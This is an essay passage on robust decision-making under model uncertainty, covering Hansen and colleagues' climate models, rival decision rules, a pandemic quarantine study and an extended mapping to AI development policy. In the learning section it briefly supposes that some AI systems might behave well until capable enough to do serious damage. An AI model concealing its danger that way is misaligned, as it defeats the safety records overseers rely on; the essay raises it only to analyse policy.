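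For a planner who trusts the baseline, the largest part of the value of research is the better chance of a discovery, worth 1.70, while the value remaining after news about damages is 0.86. For an uncertainty-averse planner with a ξ of 0.05, these values rise to 2.77 and 4.07. Such a planner therefore funds research early in large part to be further along when the news about damages comes.

### Why doubting research can lead to more of it

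Greater aversion to uncertainty usually makes an uncertain investment less attractive, and that effect is present here too, so it seems odd that a planner who doubts that research will succeed would spend more on it. In a simplified version of the model, where the damage curve is known and only discovery is uncertain, the median wait for a discovery is 33 years under the baseline probabilities. Under the adjusted probabilities, it is 43 years at a ξ of 0.1 and 66 years at 0.05.

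The opposing effect comes from the value of a discovery. As aversion rises, the planner's welfare without the clean technology falls a lot, because so much could still go wrong. Welfare after a discovery falls much less, because the discovery removes a major source of uncertainty, though a hazardous technology might not. So the gap between the two welfare levels, Δ, widens.

The adversary's problem shows how the effects combine. In welfare terms, and per unit of baseline probability, a slightly higher chance of discovery is worth

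ξ · (1 − exp(−Δ/ξ)).

When ξ is very large, this value is Δ. As ξ falls, Δ grows and can raise the value, but the value can never exceed ξ, because ξ is the adversary's penalty for ruling out that chance of discovery altogether. Suppose Δ is 0.02 for a planner who trusts the baseline, 0.03 when ξ is 0.1, 0.05 when ξ is 0.05 and 0.2 when ξ is 0.01. With these invented numbers, the value rises from 0.020 to 0.026 to 0.032, then drops to 0.010. It drops because the adversary can now make a discovery look almost impossible for a small penalty, even though the discovery would be worth more than before.

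The full calculation includes other terms, such as the effect of research on later investment, but it has the same shape. In the simplified model, the results are:

| ξ | ∞ | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research, share of output | 0.75% | 1.51% | 2.83% | 2.88% | 2.43% | 2.00% | 1.55% |

Barnett and colleagues argue that a preference for resolving uncertainty early can't fully explain the extra research. Robust preferences of this kind do imply a preference for early resolution, but either of the two effects can dominate under the same kind of preferences.

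Even at a ξ of 0.007, research is about twice what a planner who trusts the baseline would choose, so it has dropped from its peak but remains well above its starting point. The decline could still matter in practice because it begins at a ξ of around 0.01. That corresponds to a ξ of 1 on the older scale, a value the same researchers had found hard to dismiss in the 2022 model.

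## Objections and rival decision rules

### One set of probabilities

Most climate economists use expected utility, the conventional averaging rule with a degree of risk aversion built in. William Nordhaus's models use it, as does the extension by Yongyang Cai, Kenneth Judd and Thomas Lontzek. They added random economic growth and climate tipping points, and found that both risks substantially change the social cost of carbon.

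Supporters of expected utility theory argue that doubt about models needs no special treatment. A planner who thinks two climate models are equally likely to be right can average their forecasts into a single probability distribution, and risk aversion already measures how much the planner dislikes bad outcomes.

Some of the mathematics is on their side. In the invented example, take a planner who fully trusts the fifty-fifty weights but feels a loss of L as a harm of exp(L/ξ). That planner ranks the policies exactly as the robust planner does. With ξ at 4, both cut early, and nobody watching could tell whether the planner distrusts the probabilities or just hates large losses. Barnett and colleagues concede that some of their 2026 results have this property. Leaving aside the averaging over climate models, a planner with a ξ of 0.1 behaves like one who trusts the baseline and has a risk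 aversion of 11. At 0.05 the matching figure is 21. (Both fit the formula 1 + 1/ξ.)

Hansen and his coauthors interpret the planner's caution as a concern for robustness rather than as risk aversion. They think this interpretation suits a field where many risks can't yet be quantified, and it lets them consider doubts about one part of the model at a time. Risk aversion applies to every gamble, so it gives a planner no reason to doubt the probabilities for technology while trusting those for damages.

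The size of the numbers is another reason to read them as doubt about the odds rather than as risk aversion. Someone with a risk aversion of 21 would give up about 7 percent of their consumption for life to avoid a fair coin toss that would raise or lower it by 10 percent. Few people would give up that much when they know the odds, but doing so is easier to defend if they doubt them. The choice of reading makes little difference to the policy itself, so a government that accepts only expected utility could still adopt much of the 2026 policy, provided it was willing to defend that much risk aversion.

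*Discounting the Future*, a study of how much people would pay to avoid climate disasters, takes a middle course. It separates the decision-maker's aversion to measurable risk from their aversion to ambiguity because economists know so little about damage functions.

### A ceiling on warming

Granger Morgan and colleagues (2017) and John Pezzey (2019) prefer to set climate policy without a damage function. They argue that nobody can know the damages from high levels of warming, so more research won't settle disputes over the social cost of carbon. Governments can instead agree on a ceiling for warming, such as the Paris Agreement's 2°C, and ask economists for the cheapest way to stay under it. The carbon price is then based on the cost of cutting emissions, for which there are at least some data.

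Barnett and colleagues reply that a hard ceiling is an extreme damage function, in which damages become very large the moment the limit binds. Setting a carbon budget also typically means treating climate sensitivity as known. With the range of sensitivities from the 2020 paper, and ignoring other greenhouse gases, a 2°C ceiling allows total emissions of 2.27 trillion tons of carbon if sensitivity is at the 5th percentile, 1.16 trillion at the average and 0.79 trillion at the 95th percentile. The world has already emitted about 0.7 trillion. At roughly 10 billion tons a year, the remaining budget would last more than 150 years, about 45 years and less than 10 years, respectively.

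Climate scientists deal with this by publishing separate carbon budgets for different chances of staying under the limit, such as 50 percent and 67 percent. A government must then decide what chance is good enough, a judgement about caution much like the choice of ξ. Still, governments can negotiate and monitor a ceiling, and voters can understand one far more easily than a penalty on relative entropy. Hansen's reply shows that a ceiling doesn't remove the uncertainty, but the reply doesn't make the damage curves any better founded.

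### The smallest regret

Charles Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio object to the weights on the models. In *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, they propose minimax regret, a rule that needs no weights. A policy's regret under a model is its loss minus the smallest loss that any available policy would have given under that model. The planner picks the policy whose largest regret across the models is smallest.

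| Policy in the invented example | Regret if the mild model is right | Regret if the severe model is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emit more | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Cut early | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |

The regret-minimising planner emits more, whereas the robust planner cuts early for any ξ below about 20. If the severe model is right, emitting more loses 5 and cutting early loses 3.3. The robust planner considers the full loss of 5, while the regret-minimising planner counts only the 1.7 that early cuts would have avoided. If the two policies can be blended, with losses blending in proportion, the regret-minimising planner chooses about 47 percent early cuts, compared with about 99 percent for the robust planner at a ξ of 4.

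Minimax regret is especially attractive where a disagreement is partly ethical. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, applied it to the discount rate as well as to climate models. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a planner marks down future costs and benefits, and economists disagree about it partly because they disagree about what people today owe later generations. It would be odd to assign probabilities to the answers to that ethical question. DeCanio and colleagues instead specified a range of rates, and their analysis pointed to a relatively low one, 2 percent.

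Hansen's side would presumably reply that a planner who drops the weights ignores information. The regrets in the table would be the same whether scientists gave the severe model a 1 percent or a 99 percent chance.

Minimax regret also has the well-known oddity that adding an option can change the planner's choice between the existing ones, even if the planner rejects the new option. Suppose a crash programme is available too, with a loss of 6 if the mild model is right and 3 if the severe one is. The smallest possible loss under the severe model is now 3, so the largest regret from emitting more rises to 2.0. The largest regret from cutting early stays at 1.9, and the crash programme's is 5. The planner therefore switches from emitting more to cutting early. Under Hansen's rule, adding the programme would not change the scores of the original two policies.

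Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, give a general reason not to be troubled by this kind of inconsistency. They want to improve the welfare that real decision-makers achieve, and they don't value consistency across hypothetical choices for its own sake. That is reasonable for a planner whose options are fixed. In politics, though, people argue over which options to consider, and this rule would give campaigners a reason to add extreme proposals.

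The regret calculations for climate policy assumed that one of six prominent climate models is correct, and Dominitz and Manski now write that nothing justifies this assumption. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) accuses climate economists of "incredible certitude" about damages, but acknowledges that the 2022 regret analysis was relatively simple and left out important uncertainties, including those about damages and the cost of cutting emissions. These applications of minimax regret therefore have not addressed the uncertainty about damages that is central to Hansen's models.

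As a remedy, Dominitz and Manski multiply the regret under each model by a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1 that expresses how possible the planner considers that model. These numbers need not add up to one. In the example, lowering the mild model's membership to 0.8 and keeping the severe model's at 1 reduces the largest regret from cutting early to 1.52, which reverses the choice. The planner would have to justify the 0.8, much as Hansen's planner has to justify baseline weights.

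Dominitz and Manski also allow for a residual state, a truth that nobody has listed, and ask the planner to put bounds on welfare there. Reweighting in Hansen's models can't account for such a state, but his treatment of misspecification partly does, since it guards against unnamed alternatives close to the listed models. A truth far from every listed model remains a problem for him, and Dominitz and Manski can handle it only to the extent that the planner's bounds are credible.

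### Who chooses ξ

The results of the 2026 model depend heavily on ξ, so whoever chooses its value strongly influences the resulting policy. Barnett and colleagues say that researchers should not impose a level of uncertainty aversion on society. They report results for several values of ξ and check each value by examining the adjusted probabilities it produces, an idea they trace to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

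In the 2026 model, the baseline probability that a clean technology arrives before the news about damages is 60 percent. The adjusted probability is 47 percent at a ξ of 0.1 and 22 percent at 0.05. The steepness of the damage curve ranges from 0 to 0.33, and its average rises from 0.167 under the baseline to 0.211 at a ξ of 0.1 and 0.274 at 0.05. Barnett and colleagues call the last shift quite extreme. Inspecting these figures therefore gives some reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.05, but well-informed people could disagree about whether 22 percent is too pessimistic, and further inspection wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

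In *Robust Consumption and Energy Decisions*, Anderson, Brock and Sanstad (2016) estimated a reference model from data and developed a method for sizing the set of surrounding models that are hard to distinguish from it. They found that people who deny that climate change affects the economy but want robust decisions behave very much like people who believe climate change is real.

A rough check of this kind is possible for one part of the 2026 model. The adversary lowers the average shock to the capital stock by 0.096 standard deviations a year at a ξ of 0.1, and by 0.184 at 0.05. If those shifts were constant, a statistician choosing between the baseline and the shifted version with 50 years of data would be wrong about 37 percent of the time in the first case and 26 percent in the second, so the data wouldn't rule out either value. The check is weakest for damages at three degrees and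 the arrival of nuclear fusion, which have no comparable history, yet doubt about technology raised the cost of warming the most.

### Damage curves and invented numbers

Robert Pindyck argued in 2013 that a modeller can get almost any social cost of carbon by choosing the damage function and the discount rate, and that the equations give a false impression of knowledge. The objection also applies to expected utility and minimax regret when they rely on a damage function.

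Barnett and colleagues largely agree. In the 2021 working paper they sympathised with Pindyck's and Morgan's scepticism, declined to offer a quick fix for official estimates, and described their own use of models as "quantitative storytelling". In the 2026 paper they say that a full calibration isn't feasible and that readers should treat the results as illustrations of potentially important mechanisms.

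Using 20 damage curves is better than using one, but someone still has to choose the range. The steepest curve limits how much harm the adversary can do by reweighting. At a ξ of 0.05, the adjusted average steepness is already most of the way to that limit, so adding steeper curves would probably raise the cost of warming further. Pindyck's critique is therefore a strong objection to quoting any of the dollar figures as an estimate. It is a weaker objection to comparisons within a model, such as the finding that doubt changes research much more than it changes emissions, but these also need checking under other assumptions.

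The economists Per Krusell (2021) and Mar Reguant (2021) each responded to the 2022 paper with a *Comment on "Climate Change Uncertainty Spillover in the Macroeconomy"*, published in the NBER Macroeconomics Annual. Barnett and colleagues credit both with helping them revise earlier versions.

The US government has stopped using the social cost of carbon for most purposes. The Environmental Protection Agency adopted a central estimate of $190 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2023. In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that withdrew the federal government's shared estimates, disbanded the working group that produced them and told the agency to consider eliminating the calculation from federal decisions. In May 2025, the White House budget office told agencies not to put a monetary value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it.

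The order's objection that there was a poor basis in empirical science resembles Pindyck's criticism. However, leaving emissions out of a cost-benefit analysis has the same effect as pricing them at zero. Uncertainty about the right price is a poor argument for choosing zero, which none of the damage curves in Hansen's models implies.

### Learning all at once

Hansen's planner learns the damage curve in a single moment, if at all, and never learns the climate sensitivity. Real governments learn gradually, which could strengthen the case for adjusting policy step by step. In Ivan Rudik's 2020 model, the planner updates beliefs about damages as observations come in and also worries about misspecification.

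Barnett and colleagues answer that in their setup, observations from before the threshold don't show how steep the damage curve becomes after it. This is true only because they made the curves coincide at lower temperatures. Real damages in very hot years and places probably give some indication of the steepness. Barnett and colleagues also say that learning about climate sensitivity has been slow and that they left it out to keep the model tractable, though their equations allow the baseline probabilities to change over time.

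Gradual learning could move the results in either direction. A steady flow of information makes waiting more useful, but it could also bring bad news early enough to justify faster emissions cuts.

### The single planner and the Amazon

A single planner with a single ξ represents both Norway and Bangladesh. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out differences in people's exposure to climate change and in what decision-makers want. A policy that is robust for the world as a whole could still leave some countries badly exposed. Barnett and colleagues also suspect that regional tipping points, which their models omit, would matter more if the models included regional differences.

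A related problem is that the data are thin, because global averaging discards much of the available evidence. In *Policy Challenges Posed by Climate Change Uncertainty* (2022), presented at a New York Fed conference, Hansen warned central banks that hasty policies could backfire if they lacked credible quantitative modelling. A critic could fairly demand equally credible modelling for his damage curves.

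In *Carbon prices, forest conservation and reforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, Assunção, Hansen and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule to a case where both problems are smaller. They divide the region into 1,043 sites, each about 67.5 kilometres across, and use agricultural census and satellite data to estimate how productive each site is for cattle and how much carbon its forest could absorb. Those estimates contain errors, so the planner treats the resulting probabilities as a baseline that may be wrong. This baseline is based on land measurements, which makes it much better than one that treats 20 damage curves as equally likely.

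The planner is also more realistic. Private deforestation in Brazil has often been illegal but tolerated, and policies such as satellite monitoring, protected areas and conditions on credit cut deforestation rates by more than 80 percent between 2004 and 2012. Assunção and colleagues therefore argue that deforestation reflects how governments value the forest more than how individual landowners do.

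In their model, deforestation without outside payments reaches 20 percent of the region within 30 years, with net emissions of 15 billion tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. If Brazil receives an extra $25 for each ton of net capture, the forest absorbs 18 billion tons instead. That is an improvement of 33 billion tons, but the payments cover only 18 billion, so the effective cost is 25 × 18/33, or just under $14 a ton. Random cattle prices make little difference. Ambiguity about land productivity changes the model's implicit prices, with an offsetting effect on the payments.

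The Amazon paper shows that the rule can work with a detailed, measured baseline, and that doubting the baseline needn't overwhelm the results. But Assunção and colleagues try different carbon prices without deriving any from the harm carbon does. They don't need a damage function for global warming, so they can't use their data to answer Pindyck's objection to such functions.

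## Applying the method to AI and other new technologies

Economists have applied this approach to one threat outside climate, the COVID-19 pandemic. In early 2020, governments had to decide on lockdowns within weeks, with conflicting epidemiological models and little data to choose between them. Some officials took the uncertainty as a reason to hold back. That March, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, said he was very resistant to measures that might not help but would take away people's livelihoods.

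### A trial run in the pandemic

In 2021, Hansen and several coauthors advised governments on how to make such decisions, using school closures as their example. In *How to Make Rational, Transparent Pandemic Policy*, for Chicago Booth, he wrote that any probabilities would be close to arbitrary when there was so little information or precedent. He said leaders could start from them but should check how much their view of a policy changes when they weight the models differently. He and his coauthors favoured decisions that "remain valid for a wide range of futures and keep options open". They also suggested that a decision analyst join the scientists advising a government. Their advice was mainly about process and didn't settle how strict a lockdown should be.

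Michael Barnett, Hansen's coauthor on the climate papers, attempted that calculation with two other economists. In 2023, Barnett, Buchak and Yannelis, in *Epidemic responses under uncertainty*, combined a standard epidemic model with a simple model of the US economy. Their planner chooses what share of the population to quarantine and expects a vaccine in about a year. There are 16 possible models, from two values for each of four unknowns:

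- how many people each carrier infects at the start (1.5 or 4.5)
- the share of infected people who die (0.5 or 2 percent)
- how well quarantine works
- how much it damages productivity

If the planner knew which of the 16 models was right, the best policy would range from no quarantine to isolating 80 percent of the population, depending on the model. The planner doesn't know, and gives each model equal baseline weight.

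| | Planner who trusts the weights | Planner averse to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine at the start | None | 25% of the population |
| Peak quarantine | About 50%, near week 8 | Above 60%, around week 10 |
| End of quarantine | Week 15 | Just before week 25 |
| Peak share infected | About 15% | Below 10% |
| Share of population who die | About 1.5% | 0.25 to 0.5 points lower |

In a country the size of the United States, the difference would be roughly 0.8 to 1.7 million deaths. The simulation treats the average of the 16 models as the truth, so the worst case never happens, but the cautious planner still has fewer deaths.

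Doubts about the disease and about how well quarantine works lead this planner to choose stricter measures, while doubt about the economic cost has the opposite effect. The first effect is stronger because deaths are permanent, whereas productivity recovers once quarantine ends. Barnett and colleagues also checked whether the planner's pessimism was statistically reasonable. A statistician trying to tell the worst-case model from the baseline would be wrong at least 10 percent of the time.

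This result depends partly on the inputs. The fatality rate quadruples between the low and high models, but the loss of GDP from quarantining half the population for six weeks rises only from 6.25 to about 9 percent. The model also leaves out lasting harm from quarantine, such as lost schooling. But the main version counts deaths only as lost output, and adding a value for life itself would strengthen the case for quarantine. The lesson most likely to transfer to other technologies is that whether caution favors acting or holding back depends on which mistakes can be undone.

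### Hansen and Sargent on AI

Hansen's climate papers do not discuss AI. In the abstract for his April 2026 lecture at the University of Georgia, posted in the National Institute of Statistical Sciences' *2026 Bradley Lecture* (2026), he gave climate change as an example of a policy challenge with "deep uncertainties" and did not mention AI. In *Academy Dialogues*, Hansen (2019) argued that rich new datasets still need a conceptual framework to turn them into good policy. That argument bears on machine learning, although he was discussing data and not proposing how to govern AI.

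Thomas Sargent, who brought robust control into economics with Hansen, discussed AI at a conference in September 2026. According to a Chinese newspaper report, 新京报's *诺贝尔经济学奖得主萨金特：AI发展尚处在“开普勒阶段”* (2026), he said that the huge American investment in AI rests on dubious models and that nobody really knows what they will produce. He compared today's AI to Kepler, who found the laws of planetary motion without knowing what caused them. In the newspaper's paraphrase, robust control means asking whether a choice is best if the model behind it is right, and also whether the choice would still be bearable if the model were wrong.

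These views are Sargent's own and mostly concern investment, productivity and who will gain from AI. He urged humility, but the report contains no calculation and no recommendation about how fast to develop AI.

### From carbon to AI

Applying the climate model to AI requires a counterpart for each part of the model. The mapping below is an inference from the 2026 climate paper, and neither Hansen nor Sargent proposed it in the work described here.

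| 2026 climate model | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Emissions | Pace of AI development |
| News about which damage curve is right | Evidence of how dangerous advanced AI is |
| Research into clean technology | Research into making AI safe |
| Competing climate models | Competing forecasts of AI progress |
| Social cost of global warming | Harm to society from slightly more advanced AI |

A government can't use the climate results to decide how to divide its effort between slowing AI development and safety research. If the mapping were exact, a planner who distrusted the probabilities would slow development a little and spend much more on safety research. That pattern depended on the cost of ending emissions without a discovery, though, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI. Slowing the most advanced systems might cost little while most of the economy doesn't depend on them, or it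 might cost a great deal if they would soon have sped up growth.

### Forecasts in place of physics

Forecasts of AI progress disagree at least as much as climate models do. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Later that month, in a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

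The two forecasts concern somewhat different questions, but suppose a planner treats them as two models of whether AI will overtake the experts within about two years. Suppose the chance is 50 percent under the first and 20 percent under the second, so that equal weights give a baseline of 35 percent. If having no safeguards ready in time would cause a loss of 10, waiting to prepare has an expected loss of 5 under the first forecast and 2 under the second. With ξ at 4, the adversary raises the weight on the first forecast to 0.68, and the adjusted chance becomes 40 percent. However small ξ is, reweighting the two forecasts can't push the chance above 50 percent.

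The climate planner's baseline is much better founded than one for AI. Climate models share well-tested physics and can be compared with a long temperature record. Forecasts of AI progress rely heavily on extrapolating trends and on judgement, so they resemble Kepler's laws, which described how planets move without explaining why, more than Newton's. They also rest on a far shorter record of observations.

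AI forecasts can also change quickly. Before the November update, even the AI Futures Project author who expected the fastest progress gave only even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. After the update, all the authors thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A planner who had fixed the baseline a year earlier would have been guarding against errors in an outdated forecast.

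Timing is also only part of the uncertainty. Two forecasters who agree on when AI will overtake people can still disagree completely about whether it will then be safe, and there is no agreed damage function for the harm it might do. The climate papers give equal weights to 20 damage curves, which is already hard to defend, so equal weights would be even harder to defend for AI.

### When the breakthrough may do the harm

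In the 2026 climate model, a breakthrough ends emissions. An AI breakthrough could similarly end the danger from advanced systems if it made them reliably safe, but it could also create that danger, which changes the mathematics of the model.

The climate model's formula for the value of a slightly higher chance of discovery, ξ · (1 − exp(−Δ/ξ)), still applies, but the welfare gain Δ is negative if the breakthrough is harmful. The adversary makes a good breakthrough less likely and a bad one more likely, so a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. With ξ at 0.05, a breakthrough that would raise welfare by 0.05 is worth 0.032, while one that would lower it by 0.05 is worth −0.086. If the baseline odds are even that a line of research leads to one or the other, the research is worth nothing to a planner who trusts those odds, but the robust planner would spend resources to slow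 it down.

Pure safety research would still have a positive Δ, but a lot of research probably makes AI both safer and more capable. The planner would then need probabilities for which effect will be larger, and those would be especially hard to justify.

Unlike most emissions cuts, slowing AI down could also mean giving up cures for diseases or much higher incomes. In *The AI Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2024) uses expected utility to weigh those gains against the risk of extinction. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly chance of killing everyone, and society chooses when to stop using it. He values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption.

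With logarithmic utility, a modest degree of risk aversion, society continues as long as

growth rate > yearly chance of extinction × value of life relative to consumption.

At the start, annual growth of 10 percent exceeds the expected annual loss of 6 percent (a 1 percent chance of extinction times a value of life of 6), so society goes ahead. The value of life rises as people get richer, and the gain and the loss become equal after 40 years. By then, consumption has grown 55-fold, but the accumulated chance of extinction is about a third. With a risk aversion of 2, society stops after about four and a half years, when the accumulated chance of extinction is 4 percent.

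Jones treats the yearly chance of extinction as known, but doubt about it could easily reverse the decision. At 2 percent a year, the right-hand side starts at 12 percent, so even the society with logarithmic utility would never begin. The break-even point is about 1.7 percent, and nobody can yet distinguish 1 percent from 2 percent. Doubt about the benefits could favor going ahead, because Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would also greatly reduce ordinary deaths. Those deaths are as permanent as the ones in the pandemic model, so a cautious planner can't treat delay as a purely temporary loss.

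### Harms too large for the rule, or missing from it

The possibility of extinction exposes a more basic problem with the decision rule. On Jones's scale, extinction is a loss of 6, where a loss of 1 means permanently giving up about 63 percent of consumption. A ξ of 0.1 on this scale implies a risk aversion of 11, as it does in the 2026 climate model. Give extinction a baseline probability of one in a billion. The score is

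0.1 · log(10⁻⁹ · exp(60) + 1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 3.93.

The planner would therefore treat a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction as just as bad as the certain, permanent loss of 98 percent of consumption. This is because the adversary multiplies the odds by exp(60), about 10²⁶, which makes extinction practically certain. A risk-averse planner who fully trusted the probabilities would have the same problem, but interpreting the planner's caution as doubt about the odds no longer makes it easier to defend.

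Hansen's check would catch this, since no informed person would entertain those adjusted probabilities. The planner could raise ξ to 2, which would keep a one-in-a-billion chance negligible and turn a 1 percent chance into 17 percent. But a ξ of 2 implies a risk aversion of only 1.5, so the planner would hardly respond to doubts about jobs, growth or other smaller effects. Hansen's framework allows separate penalties for different kinds of doubt, which would help, but someone would then have to choose a penalty specifically for extinction.

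By contrast, the method gives no weight to a harm that nobody has imagined, because its baseline probability is zero and reweighting can't change that. The adjustment for misspecification has the same limit, since it can only alter the chances of outcomes that the model already allows. So the policy could depend almost entirely on whether someone included a remote catastrophe among the possible outcomes. This matters less for climate, where the damage curves in Hansen's models are bounded and researchers have studied the main physical mechanisms for decades.

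### Learning by waiting or by using

Evidence about AI may arrive much sooner than evidence about severe warming. The planner in the 2026 climate model typically waits decades for news about damages, but developers can test a new AI system within days. Keeping options open is more useful when evidence arrives often, but how useful depends on what produces the evidence.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity but might turn out to be disastrous. Some sectors that have adopted it could not switch back after a disaster. As time passes without one, society becomes more confident that the technology is safe. The best policy is therefore to adopt slowly at first and faster later. If the damages are large and grow in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth can justify slower adoption.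 Unregulated companies adopt too quickly because they don't bear all of the damage.

This case for going slowly requires no aversion to ambiguity, because the planner uses ordinary expected utility, but it does require that society can learn about harms while it waits. Joshua Gans (2025) shows in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that if society learns about harms only by using AI, the argument generally supports faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible.

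An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and that if it is, it causes disasters at a rate of 10 percent a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 8 percent. If the disaster rate is instead proportional to use, and society has held use to a tenth of the full level, ten years without a disaster reduce the chance only to 18 percent.

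Hansen's approach would also treat the disaster rate as uncertain. If dangerous technologies produce disasters at 2 percent a year rather than 10, ten years without a disaster reduce the chance of danger only to 17 percent, even at full use. A robust planner would therefore be less reassured by a good safety record. Some AI systems might also behave well until they are capable enough to do serious damage. Early experience would then provide little evidence about the danger, much as mild warming provides little evidence about the steep part of a damage curve in Hansen's models.

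Testing in controlled conditions might avoid some of this dilemma, because it can produce evidence without wide use. In the mapping, safety research is therefore partly a way to learn about damages earlier. The 2026 climate model does not include this option, because its research brings a clean technology closer but does not reveal the damages.

### Rivals instead of a planner

Rival companies and governments are developing AI, and each has its own worst case. In climate policy, countries have an incentive to leave emissions cuts to others, but a country that cuts its emissions still reduces total warming somewhat. A country that slows its AI development may mainly let a rival get ahead, and that rival may be less careful.

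Aversion to uncertainty can then speed development up. Suppose two countries each choose whether to slow down or race, with these invented losses for the country choosing:

| Choice | Loss if the rival slows down | Loss if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 2 | 6 |
| Race | 3 | 5 |

The two countries are better off if both slow down. If each thinks there is a 55 percent chance that the other will slow down, slowing down has an average loss of 3.8 and racing has an average loss of 3.9, so countries that trust those odds both slow down. With ξ at 4, the scores are 4.29 for slowing down and 4.02 for racing, so both race. This is because the adversary raises the odds of the most harmful outcome, which for a country that slows down is that its rival races.

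A single planner for the whole world would not have this doubt. For separate countries, reducing it may matter more than agreeing on a value of ξ. If inspections made each country 80 percent confident, rather than 55 percent, that the other was slowing down, slowing down would score 3.18 and racing 3.49, and two equally cautious countries would both slow down.
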